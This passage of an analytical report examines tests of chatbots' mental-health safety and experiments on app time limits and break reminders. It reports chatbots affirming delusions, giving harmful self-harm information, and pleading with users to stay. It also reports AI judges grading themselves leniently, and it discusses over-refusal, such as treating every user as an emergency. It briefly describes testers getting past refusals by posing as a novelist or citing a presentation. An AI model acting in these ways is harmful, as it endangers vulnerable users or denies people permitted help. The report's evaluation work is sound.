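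Role-play takes a lot of expert time, so many researchers have an AI model write the user's side. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, wrote all the user's messages in advance. Each chatbot gets the same messages, but the simulated user keeps getting worse even if the chatbot's advice is perfect. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had the AI model respond to each of the chatbot's replies. This is more like a real conversation, but each chatbot faces a slightly different test. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) compromises by having a simulated teenager react in one of a few set ways, such as accepting or declining an offer of help. Testers can then compare the chatbot's next replies while keeping the details of the case the same.

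These simulated users are fairly convincing. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate their simulated users' messages, and 80% of the ratings were "broadly plausible" or better. But a plausible message may still be unusual, and these users were instructed to draw out unsafe replies.

Testers often use a second AI model to grade the replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues had the same doctors score a sample of replies for safety. The AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with an individual doctor's, compared with 0.41 between two doctors (1 would be a perfect match). The judge was therefore about as reliable as a second doctor, which isn't a high standard. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. The judge also agreed fairly well with a psychiatrist who scored whole conversations, but he had helped design the test. When the team tried other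 judges, it found that AI models graded their own replies more leniently than other models did.

| Test | Models | Sample | Who played the user | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, October 2025 | GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 120 single prompts to each model | Nobody; CCDH wrote the prompts | CCDH |
| King's College London, November 2025 | GPT-5 | Role-plays of textbook cases | A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist | The same two clinicians |
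| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, November 2025 | GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3, Sao10K Euryale | 2,160 scripted conversations with each model | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 2026 | Nine, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | 810 conversations of up to 10 turns | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Northeastern, 2026 | Eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek | Hundreds of conversations on 16 conditions | Researchers | Researchers |
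| Mpathic, 2026 | Six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 300 role-plays of 10–15 turns | Clinicians | Mpathic |

### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

One of these tests seemed to contradict OpenAI. After GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. On 14 October, the campaign group CCDH published its own comparison of the two models and concluded that GPT-5 was worse. The date comes from MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025).

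CCDH's prompts were about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, gives the results: 63 harmful replies out of 120 from GPT-5 (52.5%) and 52 out of 120 from GPT-4o (43.3%). To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician can treat the two sets of replies as independent samples and divide the gap by its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance:

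pooled rate = (63 + 52) ÷ 240 = 47.9%

standard error = √(0.479 × 0.521 × (1/120 + 1/120)) ≈ 6.4 percentage points

z = (52.5 − 43.3) ÷ 6.4 ≈ 1.4

Researchers usually want a z of at least 1.96. Two equally safe models would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time, so these totals don't show that GPT-5 was worse. CCDH would have needed about 460 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

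However, the samples aren't really independent if both models answered the same prompts, as they seem to have done. In that case a paired test is better. It looks only at the prompts on which one model gave a harmful reply and the other didn't. If *b* is the number on which only GPT-5 failed, and *c* the number on which only GPT-4o failed, then:

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

CCDH's totals mean that *b* − *c* is 11, but they don't give *b* + *c*. If GPT-5 alone failed on 13 prompts and GPT-4o alone on 2, z would be 2.8, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the split were 36 to 25, z would again be 1.4. Readers could calculate z if they had both models' verdicts for each prompt. In *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, Landymore describes several requests that GPT-5 answered and GPT-4o refused, but doesn't say how often the reverse happened.

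The totals suggest that OpenAI's improvement did not extend to prompts like CCDH's. A 25% cut from GPT-4o's 52 harmful replies would have left about 39, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 39 and the 63 that CCDH counted. OpenAI must have measured something different from CCDH, or judged it differently.

CCDH's earlier work is another reason not to read much into the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in October. For *Fake friend*, published in August 2025, CCDH repeatedly sent prompts to GPT-4o and judged 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, the same rate as GPT-5's in October. GPT-4o's rate therefore differed between the two tests by about as much as the two models' rates differed in October. CCDH may have changed its prompts between the tests, or OpenAI may have changed the model.

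CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5 isn't necessarily less safe, because the encouragement could be an offer to help find a counsellor.

### Evidence that newer models are better

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reported a more favourable result. An MIT lab found the new ChatGPT model "significantly improved" in simulated mental health crises, though it still faltered with users who felt addicted to chatbots. The lab had previously studied users' wellbeing with OpenAI.

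The finding seems to come from work by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They started with 18 real cases in which a chatbot had reportedly contributed to serious harm, and varied the user's age, sex and income. An AI judge rated whether each reply made the situation better, worse or neither. GPT-5 made things better in 86.7% of replies on average, and in 71.6% of replies about addiction, its weakest area. The averages for the other models were 57% for Google's Gemma 3, 44% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 26% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play.

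GPT-5 clearly did best of the four. But the published study included no earlier OpenAI model, so it can't show that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o. OpenAI's models also wrote the scenarios, simulated the users and graded the replies, which may have helped GPT-5.

Weilnhammer and colleagues provide a better test of progress because they compared older and newer models from the same companies, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. They scored each conversation from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful), and newer models generally scored lower, except for xAI's Grok. This doesn't contradict CCDH's result, because CCDH's prompts mostly asked for dangerous material, whereas these simulated users never directly asked for instructions. The users wanted a chatbot to confirm a delusion, for example, or to become their only friend. A company could make a model better at handling such users while also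 making it more willing to answer risky questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Because Claude models had played the users and graded the replies, the researchers tested Sonnet again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still well below GPT-5's 3.02. That is reassuring, but retesting the other chatbots in the same way would have been fairer. One researcher works for Microsoft, which makes the rival chatbot Copilot, and another is a paid consultant to its AI division, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. The study did not test Copilot.

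The clinicians in the King's College London role-plays were much more critical of GPT-5, finding that it "affirmed, enabled and failed to challenge" delusional beliefs, according to Lawes. The OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) adds that GPT-5 failed to flag risky behaviour. Weilnhammer and colleagues likewise found that chatbots did worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania. A few role-plays can show that ChatGPT sometimes fails badly with such users, but not how often.

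### Suicide and other conditions

The Northeastern researchers found that most chatbots now resist repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm, which the same team had earlier found badly lacking. Protections for other conditions, including eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder, were much weaker. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had an overall failure rate of 81%, and Claude did best.

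The researchers were trying to make the chatbots fail, sometimes by hiding the user's intent, for instance by posing as a novelist, so the 81% doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT fails ordinary users. A chatbot could pass this test by refusing every such request, including those from real novelists. The study mainly shows how much the companies' promises leave out, and the failures don't necessarily contradict their claims. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published policies on suicide and self-harm, but the university points out that these don't explicitly cover many of the other conditions.

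Mpathic reached similar conclusions using role-plays designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in the suicide test, and GPT-5.2 consistently avoided harmful replies. All six models did worse in a separate test on eating disorders, where they missed subtle signs such as food restriction that the user presented as fitness or discipline. Leading AI companies pay Mpathic for advice, so it isn't fully independent, but its findings aren't all favorable to them. Other studies also found that models handle obvious danger better than hints. In the MIT simulations, GPT-5 improved the situation in 76% of replies at the earliest stage of a crisis and 93% at the fourth stage, when the signs were much clearer.

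### Tests from late 2026

Benson and colleagues (November 2026) found that all eight models they tested recommended human help much more often for mild symptoms than for none. The models differed widely as the symptoms became more severe. Telling a model to play a fictional character substantially reduced its referrals, which matters for companion apps. The researchers used Character.AI characters with more than 100 million chats each. They don't treat a high referral rate as a sign of quality, because a chatbot that added a helpline number to every message would have a perfect rate.

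*DistressBench* (October 2026) scores chatbots' crisis support on several dimensions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.764, Claude Fable 5.1 0.716 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 0.689, each with a margin of error of about 0.01. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored 0.736, almost the same as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sol's score was closer to Kimi K3's than to Terra's, so a claim about "ChatGPT" is hard to check unless OpenAI names the model.

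*DistressBench* also had to deal with missing replies. Claude Fable 5 returned nothing in 13 of 114 attempts at conversations about cultural or spiritual crises, and its score depends partly on how those attempts are counted. Testers could reasonably leave them out if a technical fault caused the missing replies, but they should count as failures if users of the app would also get a blank screen.

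*VERA-MH* (2026), an open, reusable test, covers only suicidal thoughts and measures whether the chatbot is safe, not whether it helps. The other tests in this section also mostly measure safety. None of them can show that a chatbot improves wellbeing, because simulated users have no wellbeing to improve.

### Why outside tests and company figures disagree

OpenAI made two objections to CCDH's results in a statement to The Guardian, which Landymore quotes. One was that the results did not reflect improvements it had made in early October. That seems to be true, but it doesn't make the results wrong. The 65% cut in undesired responses that OpenAI reported, described earlier, was relative to the August version of GPT-5, and CCDH had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o before the update. GPT-5 could have been worse than GPT-4o on some prompts in August and much better by late October. The King's College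 London findings appeared on 30 November, but that doesn't show which version the clinicians were talking to.

OpenAI also objected that CCDH had used its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model, rather than ChatGPT, which has additional safeguards. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) ran the same attempts to elicit harmful content through both routes. They succeeded in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% in ChatGPT. They couldn't tell whether the lower rate came from ChatGPT's safeguards, which would support OpenAI's objection, or from the model, because the app was mostly running a smaller one than they had reached through the API. With Gemini, they succeeded in 67% of attempts in the app and 62% through the API.

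A company therefore can't assume that its app is safe just because the failures came from the API. CCDH had also tested the app. To test OpenAI's complaints form in September 2025, it used ChatGPT through a teenager's account. CCDH says it sometimes got past a refusal by adding that the request was for a presentation. It published a few of the replies, with the harmful parts removed. These show that such failures happened in the app, but not how often.

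Memory is another difference, because new accounts and API conversations have no history. The safety notes that OpenAI carries between conversations can't help a simulated user who has never talked to ChatGPT. A test on a new account would also miss any harm that comes from months of growing familiarity. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how to test for this. An AI-generated person talks to a model over 60 sessions, has a crisis after the thirtieth, and in some versions later insists that everything is fine. The researchers then check whether the model simply accepts this claim. They used an open model, Gemma 4. Testing ChatGPT the same way would require dozens of sessions per account.

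Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots' replies became more concerning as conversations went on, especially with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. When they replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue, the chatbot's later replies were also somewhat safer for at least five turns. Concerning replies apparently tend to make later replies worse. If most sensitive conversations are short, a company's figures for all of them could therefore look good even when testers who hold long conversations find many failures.

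The biggest difference may be in what counts as a bad reply. In its test with the teenager's account, CCDH counted any information that could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder, and anything that made them seem normal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, where older models had more often refused outright. Some replies that give limited information with a warning will therefore fail CCDH's standard and pass OpenAI's. With invented numbers, 100 replies from each model might look like this:

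| Type of reply | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses or only offers help | 57 | 47 |
| Gives limited information with a warning | 23 | 43 |
| Gives detailed, dangerous information | 20 | 10 |

The rate of harmful replies rises from 43% for the older model to 53% for the newer one if the last two rows both count as harmful, but falls from 20% to 10% if only the last row counts. The same results would therefore support both a campaign group's report that the newer model was more harmful and the company's report that it had halved dangerous replies.

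Warmth raises a similar problem. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) records whether a chatbot tells a suicidal user that it cares or that it is staying with them. Some clinicians may find such a message comforting, while others may worry that it encourages dependence. In October 2025 OpenAI made supporting users' relationships with real people an explicit goal for ChatGPT, but that goal does not establish how affectionate a chatbot can be with someone who has just refused to call a helpline. Benson and colleagues note that researchers and clinicians have no widely accepted standard.

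### What a fair replication would need

To check a company's score fairly, outsiders would need access to the product the score describes. For OpenAI's October figures, that means both the August and October versions of GPT-5, with the same standing instructions, filters and rules for moving sensitive conversations to another model. The company should also label each reply with the model that wrote it, which would have solved Steel and colleagues' problem. Because companies retire old models, they would have to keep these versions available to researchers for perhaps a year.

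OpenAI could also provide research accounts with a chosen age and a ready-made history. Testers could then run the same conversation on a new account and on one with six months of chats, with memory on and off. Without such accounts, they have to build each history themselves.

The company would also need to share its full written standards and a few hundred replies that its clinicians had already graded. Outside clinicians could grade those replies without seeing the original grades. If they disagreed with the company's clinicians much more often than those clinicians disagreed with each other, the two groups would be applying different standards, and comparing their failure rates would be of little use.

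Testers should send the same prompts to both versions several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and publish the paired verdicts. They should keep some prompts secret until the test is over so that the company can't train its model to pass. They should also avoid relying on a single AI model to play the user. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) rotated three models from different companies through that role. It also included simulated users who weren't suicidal, which can reveal whether a chatbot treats everyone as an emergency.

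Finally, the company could run its own automated grader on the replies that the outsiders collected. If the grader approved most of the replies that outside clinicians had marked as harmful, the company's high score would reflect its grading more than its chatbot's behaviour.

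## Experiments on time limits and break reminders

Finding out whether a feature helps anyone requires comparing real users who have it with similar people who don't. Test accounts and simulated users can't show this.

People who choose to set a limit are a misleading sample because many do it after a week of unusually heavy use. Suppose someone who averages 100 minutes a day on an app has a week of 140 minutes a day, sets a limit, and then goes back to 100. Her use has fallen by 29%, but it would have fallen just as far without the limit. Comparing people who set limits with people who don't can also mislead. Those who set limits may be unusually determined to cut down, which makes the tool look more effective than it is, or unusually heavy users, which makes it look less effective.

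The company behind one sec, an app that makes people pause before they open other apps, advertises that it cuts app usage by 57% and improves life satisfaction. Its data come only from users who opted into the company's studies and filled in surveys at the start and the end, so they probably leave out people who found the pauses irritating and deleted the app in the first week.

A randomised experiment avoids these problems because chance decides who gets the feature, so the two groups should be alike in everything else.

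### TikTok's test of its 60-minute limit

TikTok ran an experiment on the 60-minute daily limit that it introduced for under-18s in 2023. The result came out a year later, when Kentucky sued the company and failed to redact its complaint properly. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the limit's prompts cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, a fall of 1.4%. An average that high means some teenagers kept using the app after 60 minutes.

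Kentucky alleges that TikTok never meant the limit to reduce use by much. Louisville Public Media's *AG Coleman sues TikTok* quotes a passage about three "success metrics" for the tool. The first was raising public trust in TikTok through media coverage, and none of the three was time spent. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The complaint also alleges that an executive approved the limit only on condition that it barely affected TikTok's "core metrics", and that the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10%.

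The 10% threshold counts partly in TikTok's favor. It implies that the company was prepared to lose up to 11 minutes of use a day per teenager, about seven times what it lost. Kentucky acknowledges that the fall was much smaller than TikTok had expected and accepted. But TikTok seems to have planned only for the limit reducing use too much, not for it having little effect, and Kentucky alleges that the company left the design alone after seeing the result.

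TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". That may be true of the chat messages, since a remark by one project manager isn't company policy. His reply is less convincing about the 1.4% figure, which TikTok could put in context by publishing the study.

The press accounts leave out how many teenagers took part, how long the test lasted and whether it had a control group. Allyn and colleagues describe 108.5 minutes as the figure "beforehand", which could mean that TikTok compared the same teenagers before and after. In that case a school holiday could easily have hidden a larger effect or produced the small one. If TikTok did use a control group, its result is probably more precise than anything an outsider could produce. Suppose teenagers' daily use has a standard deviation (a measure of how much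 people differ) of 90 minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 minutes, a simple comparison would need about 56,000 teenagers in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 90² ÷ 1.5² ≈ 56,000

Adjusting for each teenager's earlier use would reduce that number a lot, but it would still be far larger than most academic researchers can manage.

### Limits that people set for themselves

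The best independent experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), found a much larger effect. The analysis covered 1,933 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. All of them installed an app that recorded their phone use, and a randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits on other apps. Over 12 weeks, that group spent an average of 22 minutes a day (16%) less on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers than people who couldn't set limits with the app. The effect shrank only slightly during the experiment.

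These limits were harder to get round than TikTok's. When time ran out, the app closed. The researchers randomly gave people one of five versions. Only one version, given to about a fifth of the group, let people extend the limit immediately. Three made them wait two, five or 20 minutes first, and one allowed no extension. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise it on impulse. Only about 4% used an option to abandon limits permanently.

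The surveys also asked participants how much time they would ideally spend on each app and encouraged them to set matching limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that 89% of the group used the feature. In the original paper, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits to the end. The researchers expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without the guidance.

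How much smaller depends mostly on uptake:

average effect = share who keep the limit on × cut among those people

If the whole 16% fall came from the 78% who kept their limits, those people cut their use by about 20%. If a company offered the same tool in a settings menu and only 10% of users turned it on and left it on, the same 20% cut would lower average use across all users by 2%. The tool would work just as well for the people using it, but the company could not honestly claim that it had changed how its users in general spend their time.

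The calculation assumes that people who keep limits on use the app as much as everyone else. If they use it twice as much, the same 20% cut lowers the overall average by 4%. By the same formula, TikTok's 1.4% fall could mean that 7% of teenagers cut their use by a fifth while the rest ignored the prompt, or that nearly everyone stopped a minute or two earlier. These are quite different products for a parent, and the average alone doesn't show which one TikTok offers.

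### Pauses before an app opens

Some tools interrupt people at the start of a session instead of the end. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) tested this on 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17, using a version of one sec. The authority recorded their normal use for two weeks and then randomly gave them one of three prompts for four weeks:

- *Waiting* (93 teenagers): each time they opened a social media app, they had to wait six seconds and then confirm that they still wanted it.
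- *Planning* (89): each time, they had to choose how long to stay, and they got a reminder when the time was up. To continue, they had to complete a small task and choose again.
- *Reflection* (87): every fifth time, they had to give their reason for opening the app and say how they felt.

Daily use fell by 36% with waiting and 31% with planning, but hardly changed with reflection. For a teenager who spends three hours a day on social media, either reduction would be about an hour a day.

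The experiment had no group without prompts, and the authority compared each group with its own first two weeks. That would normally be a serious weakness, since teenagers may use their phones less as the school term goes on. The reflection group makes up for much of it, because its members were assigned at random and took part during the same autumn, so any seasonal fall should have appeared there too. Their use during school hours fell by 7%, compared with about 40% in the other two groups. The waiting and planning prompts probably account for most of that difference.

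There are other reasons for caution. The authority recruited 400 teenagers, but many never got the app working or had faulty data. Those who finished earned a gift card worth about €54. The software recorded only the apps that teenagers had linked on their phones, so it would have missed a switch to TikTok on a laptop. Four weeks is also short. Dismissals, where a teenager saw the prompt and decided not to open the app, peaked on the first day and then settled at a lower rate.

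Teenagers in the waiting group opened social media 59% less often, but each visit lasted 40% longer, so the time they spent fell much less than the number of visits. This casts doubt on one sec's advertised claim of 57% less use. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media sessions that people regret, describes the underlying result as 57% fewer *openings* of the chosen apps in a six-week trial with 280 people. *Time* magazine described it as 57% fewer *attempts* to open them. Neither is a measure of time spent, so if visits became longer, as they did in Denmark, time would have fallen by less than 57%.

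People also tire of these tools. Haliburton, Grüning and Riedel followed one sec users for an average of 13.4 weeks and found that they tried to open the apps less often, but also took periodic breaks from the pauses. The users had chosen the tool and Riedel founded one sec, so the results are probably close to the most favourable that could be expected. *Before You Scroll Again* reviews research in which smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect faded over two weeks.

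### When a limit raises use

A limit can also backfire. Nesi's *Are screen time limits backfiring?* summarises ten experiments that Silverman, Srna and Etkin reported in 2023. In one, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, set a limit with TikTok's own tool, then used the app for two more days. The most popular limit was 60 minutes, although most people who chose it had been spending far less time than that. Only the 29% of participants who chose the lowest option, 40 minutes, cut their use.

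This test had no control group, and people who picked the strictest limit may have been about to cut down anyway. The team's other experiments handle this better but are less like real life. More than 3,000 adults divided five or six minutes between something enjoyable, such as browsing Pinterest, and a dull task, often for pay. Some, chosen at random, set a limit on the enjoyable part. In most cases they spent more time on it than people with no limit. The researchers attribute this to people treating a limit as a budget that they feel free to spend. When the team randomly assigned people to choose a very low limit, it reduced the time they spent on the enjoyable part.

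Five minutes of Pinterest is very different from months of TikTok, but if the budget effect carries over, a default limit of 60 minutes could encourage a teenager who normally watches for 30 to watch longer.

Participants also misjudged the effect of the limits. In one experiment, 51% thought the limits reduced their time and only 8% realised that they increased it. A company's survey showing that users find its time limit helpful is therefore weak evidence that they spend less time on the app.

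The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) describes a similar result. Galvan and Newman found that TikTok's reminders and limits led people who were less sceptical of advertising to open the app more often and stay longer, apparently because the reminders made TikTok seem more authentic. More sceptical users largely ignored them. The university's announcement gives no sample size or effect size, so the study is more a reason to look for this effect elsewhere than proof that it is common. TikTok's 1.4% average fall could also combine decreases for some users with increases for others. For example, if half of teenagers cut their use by 10% and the other half increased it by 7.2%, the average would fall by 1.4%. TikTok could check this by comparing the results for different kinds of users.

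### From less use to better wellbeing

All the figures so far are for use. Companies offer these features for people's welfare, and there the evidence is much thinner.

In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who could set limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to their phones or using them longer than intended. Their overall wellbeing rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. In a second treatment, some people earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They used their phones 56 minutes less a day, a 39% reduction, and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which was significant. Allcott and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

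Giving up an app entirely improves wellbeing only modestly. The brief cites two earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for four or five weeks. Wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations in one and about 0.05 in the other. A reminder that people can swipe away is unlikely to do more. If wellbeing rises in proportion to the time saved, which it may not, TikTok's 1.4% reduction in time would raise it by about 0.003 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 1.5 million teenagers in each group to detect a gain that small. A feature could still do more good if it removed the most harmful minutes, such as those after midnight.

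The Danish teenagers reported no change in wellbeing, social connection or satisfaction with social media. The authority presents this partly as good news, since the prompts saved an hour a day without making social media less enjoyable. But only 208 teenagers completed the final survey, about 70 in each group, so it could have missed a benefit as large as the 0.09 standard deviations gained from paying people. Detecting a gain of that size would take about 1,900 people in each of two groups, or several hundred if researchers compare the same people before and after. The waiting group did report feeling slightly less prone to overuse, but with six outcomes in three groups, chance alone would produce about one such result.

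The authority also estimated that the waiting and planning groups gained about 15 minutes of potential sleep. It measured potential sleep as the time between the last use of social media at night and the first in the morning. This is more objective than a survey answer, but it also counts time a teenager spends playing a game after closing TikTok.

Trials that ask people to cut down, without testing any particular feature, give conflicting results. In a randomised trial of 111 university students, reported in *The influence of smartphone reduction on heart rate variability* (Dale, Haider and colleagues, 2025), those who cut their phone use to under two hours a day reported better mental health than a control group that carried on as normal. The students knew which group they were in, and people who make an effort often expect to feel better for it. In an attempt to replicate a well-known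 2018 study, reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), young adults generally struggled to keep to strict limits. Those who did cut back gained no more wellbeing than people who used social media as usual. That comparison is also flawed because the people who managed to cut back had in effect selected themselves.

Many trials are also too small to be conclusive. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* (Brockmeier, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial app called Wellspent with 35 people in each group, and one author worked for the company. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.67 standard deviations or larger, which is seven times the effect Allcott and colleagues achieved by paying people.

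| Experiment | People and length | What they got | Change in use | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, as ABC News reported it | Teenagers; number and length not reported | Default prompt at 60 minutes, easy to dismiss | −1.4% | None reported |
| Allcott and colleagues, limits | Part of a sample of 1,933 adults; 12 weeks | Limits they set themselves, mostly hard to extend | −16% | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |
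| Allcott and colleagues, payment | Part of the same sample; 3 weeks of payments | $2.50 for each hour saved | −39% | +0.09 standard deviations |
| Danish authority, waiting | 93 teenagers; 4 weeks | Six-second pause at every opening | −36% | No detectable change |
| Danish authority, planning | 89 teenagers; 4 weeks | Choice of session length at every opening | −31% | No detectable change |
| Danish authority, reflection | 87 teenagers; 4 weeks | Two questions at every fifth opening | Almost none | No detectable change |
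| TikTok's own tool, as Nesi reported it | Nearly 300 adults; 4 days | Limits they set themselves | Fell only among the 29% who chose 40 minutes | None reported |

Most of these experiments also treat individuals rather than groups of friends, so they may understate what a limit could do. A teenager who leaves a group chat at nine while her friends stay until midnight may feel left out, but a limit on the whole group might suit everyone. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health* describes a planned trial designed to address this by randomly assigning whole groups of friends either to carry on as normal or to cut their phone use to an hour a day for four weeks, with a follow-up four weeks later.

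### Optional, default and hard-to-dismiss designs

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing optional, default and hard-to-dismiss limits among similar users. The studies above still show roughly how each type fails.

Optional tools fail mainly because few people use them. Allcott and colleagues note that most large platforms and devices already offer time limits, but people rarely turn them on, partly because companies put them deep in settings menus. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) reviews research on tools such as Apple's Screen Time and finds that they can reduce phone use, though the effect varies with people's motivation and how easily they can get around the restriction.

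A default limit reaches every teenager without their having to ask for it, but if they can dismiss it in a moment, it may do less than an optional tool. If 90% of users leave a default on and it cuts their use by 1.5%, average use falls by about 1.4%. In the earlier example, only 10% of users kept the optional limit, yet average use fell by 2%. A company that reports how many accounts have a limit switched on therefore tells readers very little about the limit's effect.

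TikTok's own documents give reason to expect weak results from a prompt that teenagers can override. Allyn and colleagues quote one that reads, "Minors do not have executive function to control their screen time." Excerpts released by the Nebraska Attorney General's Office include a similar admission, that young users "have minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". Yet teenagers who reach the 60-minute limit can enter a passcode and keep using the app.

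Adding a small obstacle seems to help a great deal. In Denmark, teenagers gave up on 28% of their attempts to open an app when they had to wait six seconds first, compared with 14% when they were shown the reflection questions. They couldn't decline until the six seconds were over, so they weren't just avoiding the wait. The authority thinks the pause gave them time to reconsider.

Obstacles also annoy people. One Danish teenager found it "stressful" not to be able to get in faster, and 10% of the waiting group described the experience as negative, against 5% of the planning group. A company might reasonably worry that a strict limit would drive people to delete its app or use another. Allcott and colleagues are analysing how their five versions compared, and the results should show how long a delay must be to work and how long it can be before people give up on the tool. The large effects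 so far come from volunteers and from designs that are harder to dismiss than TikTok's, so they are not good evidence for a reminder that disappears with one tap.

### Break reminders in chatbots

OpenAI got the idea of break reminders for ChatGPT from research it did with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long trial with 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT every day. The researchers wanted to know whether ChatGPT's new, more human-sounding voice affected people's emotional wellbeing, and found that it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

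That finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a trial, because the researchers assigned the voice but participants chose how much to use it. Long hours with ChatGPT may have made some people lonelier, or lonely people may have spent longer with it. If loneliness led to the heavy use, a reminder to take a break would not address the cause, and might take away some company without replacing it.

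OpenAI's safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told the reporters that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected. The colleagues' objection to the evidence was reasonable, but a break reminder takes little work to build and is easy to withdraw. OpenAI could have answered the objection by giving reminders to a random half of its users and measuring the difference.

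There appears to be no public experiment on whether break reminders in chatbots work. Outsiders can check the function claims described earlier, that OpenAI occasionally suggests breaks and that Anthropic offers optional reminders. Any claim that these features improve wellbeing currently rests on analogy with social media, where results are mixed.

The analogy may not hold, either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group said they had carried on after the study, compared with 62% of the word-game group. For most people, a companion chatbot may be less habit-forming than a word game. But the participants hadn't sought out a companion, and a study with 65 people per group at follow-up would include few of the heavy users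 who concerned OpenAI's researchers. Reminders could have an average effect close to zero across all users even if they helped, or upset, that small group.

Session length may also be the wrong trigger for break reminders. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who use chatbots, found that how often people used a chatbot, and how their use changed over time, seemed to indicate dependence better than session length did. Someone who consults ChatGPT for five minutes before every decision might never see a reminder designed for long sessions, while a programmer working with it all afternoon would see several.

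A useful trial would therefore have to measure more than whether people stop when the reminder appears. If a user closes ChatGPT after two hours and reopens it ten minutes later, the reminder has barely changed their use. In the Danish results, visits became fewer but longer, which shows that two such measures can move in opposite directions. OpenAI could randomly assign users to no reminder, the present one or one with a short enforced pause, and then compare total weekly use, late-night use, and survey answers about sleep and loneliness. It should identify the heaviest users before the trial starts and report their results separately, and with hundreds of millions of users it would have enough heavy users to do so. It should also look for harm, since a badly timed reminder could interrupt someone who was working up to asking for help.

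Outsiders could run a smaller version. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, then randomly varied its reply when they said goodbye. In some replies, the chatbot pleaded with them to stay. The same set-up could test a chatbot that suggests a break, though 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor substitute for the very long sessions that gave OpenAI's researchers the idea.

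## Usage data from platforms and from users

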